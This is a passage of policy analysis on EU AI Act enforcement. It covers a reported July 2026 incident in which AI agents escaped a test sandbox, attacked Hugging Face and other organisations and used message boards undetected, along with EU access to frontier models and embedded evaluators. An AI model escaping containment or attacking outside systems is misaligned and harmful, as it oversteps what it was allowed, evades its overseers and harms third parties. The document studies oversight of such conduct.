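The Act also does not use effects on the EU market to decide whether its rules on models apply. In competition law, the Court of Justice accepted in *Intel* (2017) that the Commission can act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. That principle determines whether EU law reaches conduct in another country, but it would not make an exempt activity subject to regulation.

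The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the text. Recital 115 says that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Legislators would have had little reason to mention development if an incident during development could never count. Article 55 also lists development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess, and under Recital 114, providers should carry out adversarial testing before a model's first release. The guidelines likewise describe risk assessment and mitigation as continuing throughout a model's life.

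The EU courts also tend to interpret exemptions narrowly and in light of their purpose. The exemption for testing protects research that has not yet affected anyone outside the company. It would be odd if it protected a company from questions about an attack on someone else's servers.

These arguments work best for a model that the provider later releases. The provider then owes duties for that model, and because those duties concern the risks of developing it, the Commission could examine how the provider dealt with those risks, including any escape. If OpenAI has since put the unnamed model on the EU market, the Commission could ask what the company changed after July and whether it took the attack into account in its risk assessment. The case is much harder for a model that never reaches the market, because the articles exempt it and preambles cannot override the articles.

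The official's version has another weakness. If the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, the provider would have to report the incident and limit the damage. But the sandbox failed before that point, when the Commission, by its own account, was not applying the rules. The Commission would therefore have trouble punishing the provider for building a weak sandbox, even though better sandboxes would prevent the next incident.

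The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by concentrating on released models. The exemption covers only testing before a model is on the market, so it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if customers in Europe could already use it. The Office would need to know what each model did. If GPT-5.6 Sol found the way out of the sandbox and the unreleased model carried out the rest of the attack, OpenAI would have a reportable incident involving a model on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol only ran a few harmless tasks while the other model attacked Hugging Face, the released model's connection to the incident would be weak.

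### The Code and unreleased models

Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to more than the Act clearly requires. They promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to protect the model throughout its life, including by guarding against it copying its own weights to an outside server. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they would struggle to argue that containment during testing is outside the Office's remit.

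On 1 December, Virkkunen said that providers may not continue to develop, market or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. Infostart presents this as a requirement of the Act, but her wording is much closer to the Code, since Article 55 of the Act sets no level of risk at which development must stop. Her words suggest that the Commission sees model development as part of its responsibility, despite what the official said about leaving the testing phase alone.

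A non-signatory would not be bound by that promise. Suppose Meta were testing an unreleased model in California and the model broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Hamburg. The Commission could not cite a commitment under the Code, and Meta could argue that Article 2(8) exempted the whole test. The hospital could still go to the police, and data protection law would still apply, but the AI Office would have to rely on a disputed reading of the Act.

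### What the Commission could do about the July cases

The agents attacked Hugging Face and the three other organisations before 2 August 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine model providers. Even if the Commission won the argument about testing, a fine for those attacks alone would be open to the objection that EU law prohibits retroactive penalties.

The Commission could act on a weakness that continued into August. If the November answers showed that a company was still testing GPT-5.6 Sol or another released model in the same kind of sandbox in September, the Commission could treat the poor security as a current breach of Article 55. It could also fine a company for giving a misleading answer, regardless of what happened in July.

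A company might refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model, arguing that the Commission can request only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. That objection would be reasonable against a request for the model's full training records, but less convincing against questions about sandboxes and monitoring, because a company probably uses much the same infrastructure and staff for its released models. The Office can therefore investigate much of what happened without first proving that the Act covers a model under test. The Commission would probably have to prove that in court only if it ordered changes to an unreleased model or tried to fine its developer for letting it escape.

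## Getting access to frontier models for testing, up to December 2026

By September 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to three advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the companies' agreement. The Commission has been able to demand access for the AI Office since August, but by early December it had not announced using this power.

### The Claude Mythos case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that the project has more than forty members, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and that they could use the model only for defence. In tests, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, one of them 27 years old, and combined flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic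 reported that Mythos succeeded in exploiting flaws on its own 72.4% of the time, while the company's earlier model Opus 4.6 almost never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos. No EU body had access.

On 11 May, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a new model and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission had already met Anthropic four or five times. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to request access for ENISA, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public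 hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and the company then invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg made the offer public on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms and set up a secure way for ENISA to use Mythos, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

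Getting access to Anthropic's Mythos took the EU more than three months. Anthropic and the EU argued over the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The US order in June that barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable then complicated the talks. The White House later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos.

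On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) put the delay at three months, while The Next Web counted five months from the April announcement. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, and neither did the UK institute, according to a person familiar with the matter.

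OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was putting Astra on sale, whereas Mythos has never been generally available. ENISA had also already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), so it and OpenAI may have had an arrangement they could reuse.

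The Commission has not said whether political pressure changed Anthropic's mind. The new powers may have helped to conclude the talks in September, but Anthropic made its offer two months before they took effect, so only the prospect of them could have influenced the offer.

### Why this was not an Article 92 evaluation

The AI Act's power to examine models is in Article 92, and there is no sign that anyone used it to get ENISA access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a formal request. The Next Web presents the access as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create, but it wrongly attributes the power to Article 55.

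ENISA joined a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, not for checking whether Anthropic complied with the Act. OpenAI described its own offer similarly. Its representative Osborne, quoted by IAPP, said it was meant to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were properly defended.

When access is voluntary, the company also largely sets the terms. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 without risking a fine. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, so outsiders do not know whether the safeguards are on or how much the tests can show.

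If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could shut down a common type of hospital server, it could warn hospitals and ask the software's maker for a fix, which is what Project Glasswing is for. ENISA might also be able to tell the AI Office because, according to Techzine, Anthropic lets the project's members share their findings with regulators. But the Commission could not request mitigation from Anthropic until the Office had done its own evaluation.

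The Commission may not have been able to force Anthropic to give access in August, because the company could have disputed that its restricted release had placed Mythos 5 on the EU market. The US restrictions created another problem. The Act makes no exception for a provider whose own government forbids it to give foreigners access, so such a provider would have to break either the Act or its own government's rules.

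CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" for a place in Project Glasswing. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. It also pointed out that the US government could end such access overnight without consulting Europe. Article 92 has since given the EU a legal right to request access, but does not remove the risk that the US government could end it.

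### Which EU bodies had access to which models

| Model | Developer | EU body | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | OpenAI | Not yet decided in May | Offered in May |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | ENISA | Granted before 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | ENISA | Granted within about a week of release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | ENISA | Confirmed on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None | Not granted to ENISA |

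The AI Office does not appear to have been confirmed as a recipient of any of these models. It came closest in May, when Regnier named it, ENISA and the Commission's digital department among the possible recipients of GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder. The Commission does not seem to have announced which of them received it.

The Office may have had undisclosed access, and its staff can subscribe to models sold to the public. But ordinary customers get the version with all its safeguards on, and the provider can close the account of someone who keeps asking for attack software.

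### Embedded evaluation

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised much deeper access. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Only days earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before the model's release. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

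The European Commission describes embedded evaluators as qualified, independent outsiders with "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They would be in place before anyone had a specific question to investigate. The Commission can also demand employee-level access for an evaluation under Article 92, but only for a particular examination, and it must give reasons.

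The Commission cannot enforce the two pledges, because they are only public promises. It could make them binding under Article 93(3) if the companies offered them as a way of reducing a systemic risk. Until then, each company can choose its evaluators and limit what they see.

Hungary wants to make the practice compulsory. By early November, it had proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, instead describes a proposal for mandatory independent evaluators. EU teams would presumably answer to a public authority, while independent evaluators might work for a private testing firm that the laboratory pays. Shortly after Amodei published another essay calling for slower development, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued on 1 December that governments had to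 act if even one head of a leading laboratory published such an essay.

The proposal would probably need a new law, because the AI Office cannot inspect a company's premises to examine a model, let alone keep staff there permanently. Most of the laboratories are also outside the EU, where its officials have no authority, so the EU would have to make accepting its staff a condition for selling models in Europe. Staffing would also be difficult, since placing three people at each of five laboratories would take 15 of the safety unit's roughly 40 staff.

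### The AI Office's workshop

On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation, to be held in January 2027. Applicants must submit a proposal for how such evaluations could work. The Office will select participants based on these proposals, combine the submissions into one document and let participants comment on it before the workshop. It particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or will soon.

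The published questions fall under three headings.

| Topic | What the AI Office asks |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | What embedded evaluators need beyond the usual criteria, how to credit confidential work, and whether a regulator should grade them |
| Access | Whether they should see internal-only models, training data, logs, monitoring systems and incident records, how long they should stay, and how to settle disputes over scope |
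| Transparency | What they may publish, when a company may delay or black out a passage, and whether the report should reveal that it did |

The workshop may also cover which risks suit this method and how to protect evaluators' independence, for example by rotating them or making them wait before they take a job with the company.

The "usual criteria" come from an earlier workshop on 15 July, where the Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a scoring system for outside evaluators. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, calls for expertise in the relevant risk and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

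The Commission's powers are least certain before a model reaches the market, including when a company uses it only internally. Evaluators whom the company lets in voluntarily could therefore see things that the Office might not be able to demand.

### What embedding adds to API access

An outside tester with API access can measure how well a released model breaks into computer systems, but cannot tell whether the company ran its own hacking tests in a properly sealed environment, or whether it published only the tests that went well. An evaluator embedded in the company could check both.

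The July incidents are good evidence for embedding evaluators. Nobody could have discovered the configuration error behind Anthropic's three intrusions by sending prompts to the finished model. But Anthropic's employees had all the access they needed and still did not notice the intrusions at first. OpenAI's agents used message boards undetected for months, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard. So evaluators would need time and their own tools for searching records, as well as access.

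The main risk is capture, meaning that evaluators come to see things the way the company does. They would work beside its staff every day, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job there. Bank supervision has had a similar problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had long stationed examiners at the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that its staff deferred too much to the banks.

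Embedding also gives more people access to secrets. Evaluators could learn about a training method worth billions to a competitor, and a spy could target their accounts to steal a model's weights. Working on the company's own machines reduces the risk of file theft, but evaluators will still remember what they learned.

The remedies for capture and leaks partly conflict. If evaluators move to another laboratory every year, they have less time to become loyal to one company, but each soon knows several competitors' secrets. Long waiting periods before evaluators can join a company would help with both problems, though they would deter some of the few people who can do this work.

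Embedding evaluators in a laboratory therefore seems worth the risk for questions about security, incidents and models in development, which outsiders otherwise learn almost nothing about. It is less necessary for finding out what a released model can do, because the Office could mostly rely on API access with the safeguards off, which exposes far fewer of the laboratory's secrets. If a laboratory chooses and pays its own embedded evaluators, their right to publish findings without its approval would be the most important protection.

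### Choices that access does not reveal

Martino Lena argues that even with good access, the AI Office would be unaware of an important kind of evidence. A safety claim depends on judgements about what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies make these judgements themselves and often present them as technical matters.

One of her examples comes from the safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. It is sensible to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than missing one, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report much lower scores for the same model.

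According to the same report, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than before. The company released Astra anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning. Martino Lena argues that better testing cannot settle how much of this loss is acceptable.

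She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development at which companies have to make such judgements. Each company would be free to make its own decisions, but would explain each decision and the reasons for it. The Office could then compare companies and question the ones that stood out.

Her argument works better for the second example than for the first. An evaluator with a version of Astra that does not refuse could test directly whether it can do the task, so better access would make OpenAI's assumption unnecessary. Even full access would not show where the limit on lost monitoring should be. The Commission can already ask a provider under Article 91 how it made such a decision, but it has to know what to ask. A common list would help it choose questions and make the answers comparable, though companies might respond with standard text from their lawyers.

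### The November open letter

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their November open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, European Parliament members Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and others joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically in 2026 because the latest models, led by Mythos, had gained dangerous hacking abilities.

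Their request for the capacity to verify companies' claims goes beyond access. To check a reported test result, the Office would have to rerun at least a sample of the test on the same version of the model. To check how much computing power a company used in training, the Office would need records of which chips ran and for how long. An API doesn't provide those records or guarantee that the model version is the same.

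The letter's signatories also asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. They said their proposals would benefit European companies too.

The European Commission has plans that would meet part of the request. In a press release, it announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. The capacity would cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office's work as a regulator by strengthening outside assessment of models. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The Commission also wants to work with ENISA on a "blueprint" to help European organisations get access to advanced models for cyber defence. The blueprint might spare the next applicant some of the months ENISA spent negotiating over Mythos, but it is guidance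 and would not oblige a company to grant access.

### No announced evaluation under Article 92

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. The November letter is indirect evidence that none was publicly known, since its signatories wanted evaluations to follow the Commission's requests for information. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions no such consultation.

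None of this rules out a confidential evaluation, since the Office could have consulted the Board in writing and the Commission does not have to publish anything about an evaluation. But it was still analysing companies' answers about safety in November, so it may not yet have had grounds for a compliance evaluation.
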